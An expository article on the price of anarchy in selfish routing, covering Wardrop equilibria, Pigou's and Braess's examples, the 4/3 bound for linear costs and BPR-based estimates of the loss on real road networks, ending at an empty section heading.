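# The price of anarchy in selfish routing: total cost, the system optimum and other measures of welfare

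## Traffic at equilibrium and traffic at its best

Selfish routing is traffic in which every traveller takes the route that is best for them alone. The resulting pattern usually has a higher total cost than the best pattern a planner could arrange. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the selfish pattern divided by the total cost of the best one. It matters to planners because it limits how much tolls, route guidance or any other control over route choice could reduce total cost on a given set of roads. The ratio dates only from 1999, but the two traffic patterns it compares are older. Defining them requires a model of a road network.

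### Roads, trips and very small travellers

Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) give the standard model in *Wardrop Equilibria*. A network consists of points, which represent junctions, and one-way links between them, which represent stretches of road. Travellers go from an origin to a destination, and each such pair of points has a fixed demand, such as 2,000 vehicles per hour. A route is a chain of links from the origin to the destination. The flow on a link is the sum of the flows on the routes that use it.

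Each link has a travel-time function t(f), which gives the time it takes to cross the link when the flow on it is f. The function is continuous and never decreases as the flow grows. The time on a route is the sum of the times on its links. The travellers on a link together spend f × t(f), and the total cost is the sum of these times over all links, measured here in hours.

The model assumes that demand can be divided without limit, so a single traveller who switches routes does not change any travel time. Game theorists call such a model non-atomic. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) had in mind the ordinary motorist, who takes traffic conditions as given when choosing a route. They excluded the armed forces and large trucking firms near their own terminals, since these put enough vehicles on the road to change traffic conditions themselves.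 Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that also supports the assumption. It shows that in games with a finite number of players, each of whom has some effect on the others, the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing route alone, approaches the equilibrium of the non-atomic model as the number of players grows.

From here on, we assume that all travellers are identical and so value an hour equally. Modelling travellers who value time differently requires a richer framework.

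### Wardrop's two principles

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British road researcher John Glen Wardrop considered two rules by which traffic might divide itself among alternative routes. Under the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible.

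Later writers call these Wardrop's first and second principles. The first describes how drivers behave, and Wardrop thought it "quite a likely one in practice", since traffic should settle into a state where no driver can shorten the trip by changing route. The second is a goal for planners, because it minimises total vehicle-hours but no driver has a reason to bring it about. A traffic pattern that meets the first principle is now called a Wardrop equilibrium, and one that meets the second is called a system optimum. When the number of trips is fixed, minimising the average time also minimises the total time.

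Wardrop knew that his first principle was a simplification. Drivers also respond to comfort and road conditions, but he left these out because they were hard to allow for. Beckmann and McGuire began with a longer list of costs (money, time, accident risk and the nuisance of congestion), then reduced it to time to get a model that could predict traffic. They noted that the result, equal travel times on all routes in use between two places, could be tested.

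In Wardrop's own numerical example, which used three invented routes, the minimum-average pattern gave an average journey time only slightly lower than the equal-times pattern did. The standard example of a large gap between the two patterns comes from economics.

### Pigou's two roads

Arthur Pigou used an example with two roads in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The passage, reprinted in full in McDonald's *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), is a single paragraph with no numbers. Pigou wrote that carts, if left alone, would divide between the roads until the trouble of driving was equal on both. Moving a few carts off one road might greatly reduce the trouble for those left on it while barely adding to the trouble on the other, so a tax on the crowded road could improve matters. According to McDonald, Pigou meant the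 roads to illustrate a general claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, and was not really writing about congestion. He eventually gave up the claim, and later editions omit the roads. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s.

Let the total traffic be 1. A wide road takes 1 hour however many people use it. A narrow road is more direct but clogs, and takes x hours when a share x of the traffic is on it. These numbers are a later addition and are now standard. For example, *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) uses them as a running example.

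Start with the equilibrium. As long as anyone is on the wide road, x is below 1, so the narrow road takes less than an hour and the people on the wide road would gain by moving. They stop having a reason to move only when x reaches 1. Everyone is then on the narrow road, everyone takes 1 hour, and the empty wide road would also take 1 hour. (Wardrop's wording, which has unused routes strictly slower, would rule this pattern out. The modern definition asks only that no used route be slower than an alternative, and it lets the pattern in.)

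For the optimum, write the average time as a function of x. A share 1 − x spends 1 hour and a share x spends x hours, so the average is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x² = 3/4 + (x − 1/2)².

The square is never negative, so the average travel time is lowest when half the traffic takes each road (x = 1/2). This minimum is 3/4 of an hour, and the average at equilibrium is 4/3 times as long.

| Share of traffic on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Average minutes, all travellers | Minutes that one more driver on the narrow road adds to the total |
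|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 15 | 48.75 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 3/4 | 45 | 48.75 | 90 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

At the optimum, half the travellers take an hour, as they do at equilibrium, and the other half take 30 minutes. This split is unstable because anyone on the wide road can cut the trip from 60 minutes to 30 by switching to the narrow one. Each switch slows the narrow road a little, and drivers keep switching until the entire saving is gone.

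### The cost a driver imposes on others

Suppose there are 1,000 drivers. Each extra driver on the narrow road then adds a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, to the trip of everyone else on it. With nearly 1,000 others on the road, these delays add up to about an hour, on top of the hour the extra driver spends. Economists call the delay to others an external cost. A driver who compares 60 minutes on one road with 60 on the other ignores this cost. The wide road has no external cost, because an extra car there delays nobody.

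For any link the calculation goes the same way. The travellers on it spend f × t(f) in total, and the rate at which this total rises with the flow is

t(f) + f × t′(f),

where t′(f) is the slope of the travel-time function. The term t(f) is the driver's own time, and f × t′(f) is the external cost. Together they make the marginal time of the link. On the narrow road both terms equal x, so the marginal time is 2x, which is what the last column of the table shows in minutes.

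Wardrop showed that the optimum makes marginal times equal across the routes in use. If they differed, moving a little traffic from the route with the higher marginal time to the one with the lower would reduce the total. Equilibrium instead equalises drivers' own travel times. A driver's own time is the average time on the route, which is the route's total time divided by the number of people who use it. In the example, the optimum requires 2x = 1, so x = 1/2, and the travel times on the two roads are unequal, at 30 minutes and 60.

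Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) studied the same problem for whole networks in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND Corporation report that Yale published as a book the following year. In *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) credit them with showing that total cost is at its minimum only if, between any origin and destination, all used routes have the same marginal cost and no unused route has a lower one.

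### The toll that closes the gap

A planner can charge drivers for the external cost they ignore by setting a toll of f × t′(f) on each link, calculated at the optimal flow. On the narrow road the toll is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, the amount of money that travellers value as much as half an hour. Travel time plus toll on that road is then x + 1/2, which equals the wide road's travel time of 1 exactly when x = 1/2. Drivers who think only of themselves therefore settle into the system optimum. Total travel time doesn't include the toll, which only transfers money from one person to another.

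Pigou warned that the tax "must be rightly chosen", so the planner must calculate the toll at the right flow. At the untolled equilibrium, the external cost is an hour. A planner who charged that amount would make the narrow road cost x + 1, more than the wide road for any x above zero. Everybody would take the wide road, and the average travel time would be back at 60 minutes.

The American economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1924 that a private owner would set the right toll unprompted. McDonald puts the argument into algebra, which can be applied to the two roads. Nobody will pay a toll worth more than the time the narrow road saves, so when a share x of drivers use it, the owner can charge 1 − x. Revenue is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2, with a toll of 1/2. This depends on the wide road never clogging, because the fixed hour there limits what the owner can charge.

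Beckmann and his co-authors extended the rule to a toll on every congested link, equal to the flow multiplied by the delay that one more vehicle causes the average user. They recognised that charging on every road was impractical, and concluded that when only some roads have tolls, the best toll is lower on a road that competes with free alternatives and higher on one that congested free roads feed into. The economist A. A. Walters, who also helped revive the idea, suggested in 1954 a special licence for driving in central London in the daytime, and the city introduced a very similar scheme in 2003.

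### What the equilibrium minimises

Two roads yield to inspection. A city does not, and what makes the theory usable at that scale is a result from the same 1955 report. For each link, plot travel time against flow, take the area under the curve from zero up to the current flow, and add up these areas over the network. Among all the traffic patterns that meet the demand, the one with the smallest sum is a Wardrop equilibrium. In symbols, the equilibrium minimises

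Σ ∫₀ᶠ t(z) dz,

with one term for each link.

The reason is that moving a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes the sum of areas by that amount times the difference between the two travel times. At the minimum, no such move can lower the sum, so no route in use is slower than any alternative, which is the definition of equilibrium. Conversely, no small move from an equilibrium can lower the sum. Because travel times never fall as traffic grows, the sum is convex (bowl-shaped), so the equilibrium minimizes it over all traffic patterns.

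On Pigou's roads the area for the wide road is 1 − x and the area for the narrow road is x²/2. Their sum, 1 − x + x²/2, falls all the way to x = 1, where everyone is on the narrow road. The sum is 1/2 there, but it is only a device for finding the equilibrium and doesn't measure the time drivers spend. Total cost is 1 − x + x², and selfish and optimal traffic differ on these roads only because the sum of the areas has x²/2 in place of x². The two problems are still closely related, because the area under the marginal-time curve, t(f) + f × t′(f), is exactly f × t(f). If drivers faced marginal times instead of actual ones, minimising the areas would therefore minimise total cost. The toll works by making drivers face the equivalent of marginal times.

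Beckmann and colleagues' result implies that an equilibrium always exists, because a continuous sum over a closed and bounded set of traffic patterns has a minimum. It also implies that the time on each link is the same in every equilibrium. If all the travel-time functions strictly rise with traffic, the flow on each link is unique as well. Otherwise the flows can differ. For example, if two roads between the same places always take an hour, any split of traffic between them is an equilibrium.

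The flows on individual roads don't always determine the flows on whole routes. Suppose traffic from A to C passes through B, with two identical roads on each leg and half the traffic on every road. The drivers who take the left road on the first leg might all take the left road on the second, or all take the right, and the flow on every road would be the same. Real networks can have far more routes than links, which allows many more such combinations. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, repeats a report of practical networks with about ten thousand links, a million origin–destination pairs and a billion routes in use. This ambiguity doesn't affect the price of anarchy. Link times determine the shortest time for every trip, and each traveller spends exactly that time at equilibrium, so all equilibria have the same total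 cost, as *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) notes.

The minimisation also lets a computer find the equilibrium. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten offered no algorithm, and Boyce and colleagues report from interviews in the late 1990s that the three had thought the computers of the day too primitive. Beckmann and McGuire did sketch a procedure for working on paper: send all traffic along the routes that are quickest at current speeds, work out the new speeds, and repeat until nothing changes. They expected the procedure to end, at least after modest changes to a network, but it may not. Suppose two identical roads each take x hours, where x is the traffic on the road. If everyone starts on one, the other is empty and takes no time, so the procedure sends everyone back and forth between them forever.

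The Frank–Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for a general class of problems, fixes this by limiting how far traffic shifts at each step. It finds the quickest routes at current travel times, as before, then shifts traffic toward them only until the sum of areas stops falling. On the two identical roads, it reaches an even split after one step and stops. Correa and Stier-Moses wrote in 2010 that the method is slow near the solution, where it tends to zigzag, and that most commercial traffic software used it, though faster methods existed.

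These results assume that the travel time on a link depends only on that link's own traffic. The assumption fails at junctions, where cars on a main road delay those waiting to join from a side street. If two links slow each other equally, the equilibrium still minimises a version of the sum. If the effects are unequal, as at that side street, there is in general no such sum to minimise. Researchers then use an inequality that Michael Smith published in 1979. It means that if every travel time were fixed at its equilibrium value, no other way of meeting the demand would take fewer hours in total.

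## The price of anarchy as a ratio of total costs

For a single network with a fixed demand, the standard price of anarchy is the total cost at Wardrop equilibrium divided by the total cost at the system optimum. Write f for the equilibrium flow on a link and g for the optimal flow. The ratio is

Σ f × t(f) ÷ Σ g × t(g),

where each sum runs over all links. On Pigou's two roads it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. It cannot fall below 1, because the equilibrium is itself one of the patterns open to the planner. It has only one value, because all equilibria of a network have the same total cost.

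The ratio depends on demand as well as on the roads. Let the traffic on Pigou's roads be r instead of 1. While r is 1/2 or less, everyone takes the narrow road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio is 1. It then rises to 9/8 at r = 3/4 and peaks at 4/3 when r = 1. Any further drivers take the wide road in both patterns, so the planner's saving stays at 1/4 while the total cost grows, and the ratio falls to 8/7 by r = 2. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, expect the same pattern more widely, because drivers' interests agree with the planner's in light traffic, and in very heavy traffic the problem is a lack of capacity, which rerouting can't fix.

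Theorists also use "price of anarchy" for a whole class of networks, such as all networks whose travel times are straight-line functions of traffic. It is then the supremum of the ratio over the class, meaning the smallest number that no network's ratio exceeds, whatever the network's shape or demand. Below, "worst-case ratio" means the number for a class, and "ratio" alone means the number for one network. A network's ratio can be far below the worst-case ratio for its class. For polynomial travel times of degree up to 4, Correa and colleagues give a worst-case ratio of 2.151, but they also cite computations by Jahn and co-authors on several realistic road networks, where the largest ratio was 1.15.

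### From computer networks to roads

The idea came from computer science. Computer scientists already used ratios to measure what an algorithm loses by having limited computing time, or by having to act before it knows the whole problem. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, introduced a ratio for what a system loses through lack of coordination. They were thinking of the Internet, whose users act without a central authority. Earlier studies had compared the optimum with the best Nash equilibrium, to find out whether good outcomes could arise unaided, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst one. In Wardrop's model, the best and worst equilibria have the same total cost.

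They called their measure the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou introduced "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), adopted it.

Unlike Wardrop's traffic model, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's had a finite number of agents, each with a fixed amount of traffic, who chose among identical parallel links and could choose at random. The cost to the system was the expected traffic on the busiest link, not the sum of all delays. Suppose there are two links and two agents with one unit each. If each agent tosses a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1. The expected cost is 3/2, while a planner would put one agent on each link and get 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the largest possible ratio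 for two identical links with any number of agents. With more links, the worst-case ratio grows without limit, though very slowly.

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) studied the same question using total cost, in networks of any shape, with Wardrop's assumption that each traveller is a very small part of the traffic. They trace the work to a conversation with Papadimitriou and others about a traffic paradox discussed below. The inventors of the price of anarchy later wrote that the concept owed much of its popularity to this follow-up.

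### The 4/3 bound, step by step

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 when every travel-time function is a straight line, t(x) = ax + b, with neither a nor b negative, so no network of this kind has a higher ratio than Pigou's two roads.

A weaker bound of 2 follows easily from the sum of areas that the equilibrium minimises. Under a straight line, the area up to x is at least half of x × t(x) and at most all of it. The equilibrium's total cost is therefore at most twice its sum of areas. That sum is no more than the optimum's sum of areas, which is no more than the optimum's total cost. Lowering the bound to 4/3 takes a different argument, and the short version here is the one that Correa and colleagues use.

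Start from Smith's inequality. With travel times frozen at equilibrium, every driver is already on a quickest route, so

Σ f × t(f) ≤ Σ g × t(f).

The right-hand side combines the optimal flows with the wrong travel times, t(f) instead of t(g). Separate the true cost of the optimum from the error:

Σ g × t(f) = Σ g × t(g) + Σ g × (t(f) − t(g)).

The last sum is the cross term, and the proof bounds it one road at a time. If a road carries at least as much traffic at the optimum as at equilibrium, its part of the cross term is zero or negative, because travel times never fall as traffic grows. If it carries less, then t(f) − t(g) = a(f − g), and the road's part is a × g(f − g). For a given f, the product g(f − g) is largest at g = f/2, where it equals f²/4. So

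g × (t(f) − t(g)) ≤ a × f²/4 ≤ 1/4 × f × (af + b) = 1/4 × f × t(f).

Each road therefore adds at most a quarter of its own equilibrium cost to the cross term. Summing over the roads gives

equilibrium total ≤ optimal total + 1/4 × equilibrium total,

so three quarters of the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

On Pigou's roads, every step of the bound holds with equality. The narrow road carries 1 at equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum, so its cross term is 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4, and the equilibrium cost of 1 equals the optimal cost of 3/4 plus this 1/4. The bound is no longer tight if the narrow road takes some time even when empty. If it takes 1/2 + x/2 hours, everyone still ends up on it and spends an hour, but the best average is 7/8 of an hour, so the ratio falls from 4/3 to 8/7.

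The original proof by Roughgarden and Tardos is longer but shows where the 3/4 comes from. It starts by halving the equilibrium flow on every link. When travel times are straight-line functions of flow, this gives an optimal pattern for half the demand, with a total cost at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Adding the other half of the travellers raises the total cost by at least half the equilibrium total, because the marginal time on each link at half its equilibrium flow equals the link's travel time at equilibrium. Any pattern that serves everyone therefore has a total cost of at least three quarters of the equilibrium total.

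The bound also covers networks in which adding a link slows everyone down. Dietrich Braess described one in 1968. It has two routes, each made up of a link that takes x hours and a link that always takes 1 hour, in opposite orders. Traffic of 1 splits evenly and everyone travels for 3/2 hours. If a new link that takes no time joins the midpoints of the routes, drivers can use both x-hour links and avoid the 1-hour ones. They all do so, and each trip then takes 2 hours. A planner would not use the new link, so the optimum stays at 3/2 and the ratio is again 4/3.

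Singla (2022), in *Lecture 21*, derives a limit on this paradox. With straight-line cost functions, new roads can raise the equilibrium total by at most a third. This is because the equilibrium total after building is at most 4/3 of the new optimum. The new optimum is no higher than the old one, since a planner can ignore the new roads, and the old optimum is no higher than the old equilibrium total.

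### Steeper travel-time functions

The proof uses straight lines only once, where it limits a road's cross term to a quarter of f × t(f). For other functions, replace the quarter with the largest share that the cross term can reach:

β = the maximum of g × (t(f) − t(g)) ÷ (f × t(f)).

The rest of the argument goes through unchanged, and the ratio is at most 1/(1 − β).

Take t(x) = x^d and write g as a fraction s of f. The share becomes s(1 − s^d), which is largest when (d + 1)s^d = 1, so s = (d + 1)^(−1/d). At that point 1 − s^d = d/(d + 1), which gives β = d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d) and the bound

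1 / (1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)).

A constant in front of x^d cancels out of the ratio. In a polynomial with several terms and no negative coefficients, the bound for each degree applies to the term of that degree. These bounds rise with the degree, so the bound for the highest degree applies to the whole polynomial.

Pigou's network attains the bound when the narrow road takes x^d hours instead of x hours. Everyone still uses that road at equilibrium and spends 60 minutes on it.

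| Degree d | Share of traffic on the narrow road at the optimum | Average minutes at the optimum | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 45.0 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 36.9 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 31.7 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 27.9 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 17.1 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 3.3 | 18.3 |

The BPR function, the formula most road planners use, has degree 4, so its worst-case ratio is about 2.15.

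The ratio in the last column grows without limit. When d is large, a road that takes x^d hours takes almost no time until it is nearly full. If a planner keeps a small fraction e of the traffic on the wide road, the rest spend (1 − e)^d hours each. That time approaches zero as d grows, so the average falls towards e. Since e can be arbitrarily small, the optimum approaches zero while the equilibrium stays at an hour. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, shows that the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to d/ln d, so it is finite only if there is some limit on how steep the functions may be.

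The same happens with the waiting-time formula common in computer networking, t(x) = 1/(u − x), where x is the traffic on a link and u is its capacity. Waiting time grows without limit as traffic nears capacity. Roughgarden's worst-case ratio for such links is (1 + √(u_min/(u_min − R)))/2, where R is the most traffic the whole network may carry and u_min is the smallest capacity of any link. The ratio is about 1.2 when R is 50 per cent of u_min, 2.1 at 90 per cent and 5.5 at 99 per cent.

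### Why two roads are enough

The worst-case price of anarchy is no higher for a city with thousands of junctions and many origins and destinations than for two parallel roads. The bound 1/(1 − β) holds for every network because its derivation treats each road separately and doesn't depend on how the roads connect.

A two-road network can reach this limit. Let t be the travel-time function and v the flow at which the cross term takes its largest share, β. The first road has travel-time function t, the second always takes t(v) hours, and the total traffic is v. At equilibrium everyone takes the first road, which is then as slow as the empty second road, and the total travel time is v × t(v). A planner who leaves only g drivers on the first road and moves the rest to the second saves g × (t(v) − t(g)), which at the best g is a share β of the total. The ratio of the equilibrium total to the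 optimal total is therefore exactly 1/(1 − β). If no single flow attains the largest share, networks of this kind still come as close to the limit as one likes.

Roughgarden sees this as both an explanation of selfish routing's losses and a way to compute them. In the worst case, all the loss comes from drivers overfilling a road that is useful when fewer people take it, and larger networks don't increase that loss.

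The construction needs a road with a constant travel time, but some classes of functions contain no constant functions. If the class has functions with every possible travel time on an empty road, many parallel roads can replace the constant one, because each carries so little traffic that it barely slows down. For narrower classes, the worst case may need many separate routes, each with several links.

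Some networks with straight-line travel times never reach the limit of 4/3. If every road takes ax hours, and so no time when empty, the marginal time on each road is double its travel time. Equalising travel times across routes then also equalises marginal times, so the equilibrium is optimal and the ratio is 1.

Only the worst-case ratio is independent of the network's shape. The ratio for a particular city depends on its roads, junctions and demand, and a planner who wants to know it has to compute both the equilibrium traffic pattern and the system optimum.

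### An optimum with twice the traffic

When cost functions can be arbitrarily steep, the worst-case ratio is infinite and therefore no use to a planner. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that, even then, the total cost at equilibrium is never more than the minimum total cost of routing twice as much traffic between each origin and destination.

The proof again starts with travel times frozen at equilibrium. Let g be any pattern that carries the doubled demand. At the frozen times, the total cost of g is at least twice the equilibrium total, because no route is quicker than those used at equilibrium. The true cost of g can be lower only on roads where g is smaller than f, and there the difference is at most g × t(f), which is no more than f × t(f). Over all roads, the difference is therefore at most one equilibrium total. Subtracting it leaves at least one equilibrium total, so the true total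 cost of g is at least that of the equilibrium.

For straight-line functions, Correa and colleagues show that an optimum with 5/4 times the traffic, rather than double, costs at least as much as the equilibrium. No smaller multiple is enough for Pigou's roads. With traffic of 5/4, the best pattern puts 1/2 on the narrow road and 3/4 on the wide one, for a total of 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, which equals the equilibrium total for traffic of 1. In general the multiple is 1 + β, or about 1.53 for polynomials of degree 4.

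The result can also guide decisions about what to build. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, a survey of the field, restates it for a network improved so that each link's travel time at any level of traffic is half its old travel time at half that traffic. Uncontrolled traffic on the improved network does at least as well as perfectly controlled traffic on the old one. For computer links with the waiting-time formula above, doubling the capacity meets this condition. The condition is harder to meet on a road. Doubling the lanes might let the road carry twice the traffic at the old speed, but the trip would also have to take half as long.

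Roughgarden and Tardos also examined what happens when travellers choose imperfectly or control more than a tiny share of the traffic. If drivers ignore differences in travel time below 10 per cent, the equilibrium total is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the optimum for twice the traffic. The original result still holds for a finite number of large users who can split their traffic among routes, provided that f × t(f) is convex on every link. It fails if each large user must send all their traffic along a single route.

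### The case for total cost

All of these results use total cost as the objective to minimise. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't require this, and other objectives would give different ratios. There are different kinds of reasons for choosing total cost, and each depends on an assumption.

Alqithami writes total cost both as a sum over links and as a sum over routes, and the two sums are always equal. A planner can therefore measure it from traffic counts and speeds on each road, without knowing which route each driver took. This measure assumes that an hour counts the same whoever spends it, because the sum over links does not record who the travellers were.

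Tolls can minimize total cost, as the half-hour toll on Pigou's narrow road does, but the planner must be able to charge on every congested link and must know how steeply travel times rise there. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) shows that priority lanes priced at marginal cost produce the optimal flow, while on some networks with straight-line functions even the best uniform price leaves a ratio arbitrarily close to 4/3. Tolls can also serve goals other than minimizing total cost. A toll worth T hours on Pigou's narrow road leaves a share 1 − T of the drivers there, so a planner could reach any other split just as easily.

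The strongest moral argument for comparing total costs is that when the total falls, the drivers who gain could compensate those who lose. On Pigou's roads the optimum makes nobody's trip longer, but this is not true in general. Suppose the wide road takes 1/2 + y/2 hours when a share y of drivers use it, and the narrow road takes x hours as before. At equilibrium two thirds of the drivers are on the narrow road and every trip lasts 40 minutes. The optimum splits traffic evenly, with trips of 30 minutes on the narrow road and 45 on the wide one. Half the drivers gain 10 minutes and half lose 5. Each driver who gains could pay one who loses the value of 5 minutes in money and still be better off.

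The planner can share the gains through the tolls. On Pigou's roads, half the drivers pay a toll worth 30 minutes. If the planner divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each gets back 15 minutes' worth and bears a net cost of 45 minutes instead of 60. This assumes that everyone puts the same money value on a minute and that making the payments costs nothing. Without the payments, calling the optimum better means accepting that one person's gain of 10 minutes outweighs another's loss of 5, a judgement about fairness that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

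A ratio of total costs also has no unit. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies both totals by 60 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can be used to compare a motorway network with a computer network, or a large city with a small one. This assumes that cost has a natural zero, and *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) replaces the standard ratio with one that adjusts for a reference.

The last reason is that sums make proofs possible. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a short argument that covers many games. At equilibrium, each player's cost is at most what it would be if that player alone switched to their part in the optimum. Adding these inequalities over all players gives the total cost at equilibrium on the left-hand side, and this step requires the objective to be a sum. If the right-hand side is at most λ times the optimal total plus μ times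 the equilibrium total, with μ below 1, the ratio is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The 4/3 proof has this form, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. For a finite number of players of equal size and straight-line costs, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the worst-case ratio rises to 5/2. Bounds proved this way also hold for the average outcome while players are still learning through repeated play, which is useful if traffic never quite settles. Ease of proof is a reason for theorists to study total cost, but it gives a planner no reason to want it low.

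### The longest trip instead

Evacuation planners may care more about when the last person arrives than about the average trip, so their natural objective is to minimize the longest trip. This is closer than the average to the original objective of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, which was based on the busiest link.

On any set of parallel roads between two places, selfish traffic minimises the longest travel time. All used roads take the same time at equilibrium, and any other split must put more traffic on at least one road, where the trip then takes at least as long as before. The ratio for the longest travel time is therefore 1 on Pigou's roads, although a quarter of the total time there is wasted. On Braess's network the ratio is 4/3, because everyone travels for 2 hours when 3/2 hours is possible.

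For a single origin and destination, Correa and colleagues show that the bound of 1/(1 − β) still holds for the longest trip. At equilibrium every trip takes the same time, so the longest equals the average, and in any other pattern the longest trip is at least as long as the average. But two parallel roads no longer give the worst case, so the shape of the network matters again. If travel-time functions can be arbitrarily steep, the worst-case ratio grows with the size of the network. Roughgarden's survey reports results by Lin and co-authors showing that it can grow exponentially with just two origin–destination pairs.

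## The BPR congestion function and the size of the loss on roads

Planners need a travel-time function for every road in a city, and they rarely have the data to estimate each one from scratch. The BPR function gives them a default. It takes its name from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which recommended it in its *Traffic Assignment Manual* of 1964. The formula is

t(f) = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (f/c)⁴),

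where f is the flow on the road, c is its capacity in vehicles per hour and t₀ is its free-flow time, the time the road takes when it is empty. Any time above t₀ is delay.

The 0.15 means that a trip takes 15 per cent longer when the flow equals capacity than when the road is empty. Because of the power of 4, doubling the flow multiplies the delay by 16, so the delay stays small over a wide range of flows and then becomes very large. On a road with a free-flow time of 10 minutes, the delay is about 6 seconds at half capacity, 1.5 minutes at capacity and 24 minutes at twice capacity.

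The power also determines the external cost, f × t′(f), which for this formula is four times the delay. A driver who loses 1.5 minutes on a full road adds a total of 6 minutes to the other drivers' travel time.

### Flow above capacity

A road cannot carry more vehicles in an hour than its capacity, but the formula gives a travel time for any f, however large. Roocroft, Punzo and Ramli (2025), in *System optimal routing and distribution of benefits on national road networks*, treat f as the number of drivers who want to use the road, which can exceed capacity, unlike the flow that sensors measure.

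This keeps the formula usable but doesn't account for the queues that form when more vehicles arrive than a road can carry. Suppose a road can carry 1,000 vehicles an hour and 2,000 an hour arrive. The queue grows by 1,000 vehicles every hour, so a driver who arrives one hour into the rush waits an hour and one who arrives after two hours waits two. If the free-flow time is 10 minutes, the BPR function gives both drivers a delay of 24 minutes. If the road is twice as long, it gives them 48 minutes, although a road's length doesn't affect how fast a queue clears at its end.

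The values 0.15 and 4 are also only defaults. Roocroft and colleagues replaced them on most of England's motorways and main roads with values fitted to sensor data, using a method that Kucharski and Drabicki published in 2017. Measured flow drops in a jam, so the same flow can occur with a fast trip or a very slow one. Density, the number of vehicles per kilometre, keeps rising as a jam gets worse, so the method fits the curve to density instead of flow. There was enough data on congested traffic to do this for 231 of the 278 links, and the rest kept 0.15 and 4. The finished model's predicted travel times were off by less than 5 per cent on the median link, but its predicted flows were off by 22 to 26 per cent.

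These faults also affect the price of anarchy. Roocroft and colleagues list a 2022 study by Belov and co-authors, who simulated vehicles on a small network like Braess's and found ratios from 1.6 to 2.6. The upper end exceeds 2.15, the maximum for any network of BPR roads. The bounds below apply to traffic that follows the formula, and traffic on a road with long queues may not.

### Why 2.15 overstates the loss

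The worst-case ratio of 2.15 comes from a road that takes x⁴ hours, and so takes no time when it is empty. Real roads have a free-flow time, which drivers spend however traffic divides among the routes.

In the general proof, free-flow time cancels out of the cross term, the sum of g × (t(f) − t(g)) over all roads for equilibrium flow f and optimal flow g, and only the delays are left. The BPR delay is a pure fourth power of the flow, so each road's term is at most 0.535 times its total delay at equilibrium. Adding up the roads gives

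equilibrium total ≤ optimal total + 0.535 × total delay at equilibrium.

Selfish routing therefore never wastes more than 53.5 per cent of the time that drivers lose to congestion. If free-flow time is at least a share s of the equilibrium time on every road, the total delay is at most a share 1 − s of the equilibrium total, and

ratio ≤ 1/(1 − 0.535 × (1 − s)).

Correa and colleagues prove this bound, and also a version for other travel-time functions with β in place of 0.535. The table applies the bound to BPR roads.

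| Highest flow on any road, as a multiple of capacity | Minutes on a road that takes 10 when empty | Free-flow share of that time | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 99% | 1.005 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 87% | 1.075 |
| 1.25 | 13.7 | 73% | 1.17 |
| 1.5 | 17.6 | 57% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 34 | 29% | 1.61 |
| 3 | 131.5 | 8% | 1.98 |

A network can have a price of anarchy near 2.15 only if it has unrealistically slow roads. If no road is above capacity, a planner with complete control over routes can cut total travel time by at most 7 per cent.

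Correa and colleagues considered the case where traffic at most doubles the travel time on any road, which they believed was true of all urban areas in the United States. The bound is then 1.365. They relied on ratios of congested to free-flow travel time that the Texas Transportation Institute published in 2005. The ratio was 1.75 in Los Angeles, the most congested city, and averaged 1.48 in very large urban areas. Because the inequality above uses only the total delay, these averages can be put directly into it, which gives upper bounds of about 1.30 for Los Angeles and 1.21 for the average very large area.

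A cruder bound holds for travel-time functions of any steepness. If every trip would take at least a fraction s of its equilibrium time on empty roads, no traffic pattern can have a total travel time below s times the equilibrium total. The ratio is therefore at most 1/s, or 2 when traffic doubles travel times. A later section explains how using free-flow time as a reference cost changes what the ratio measures.

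### A BPR road beside an uncongested one

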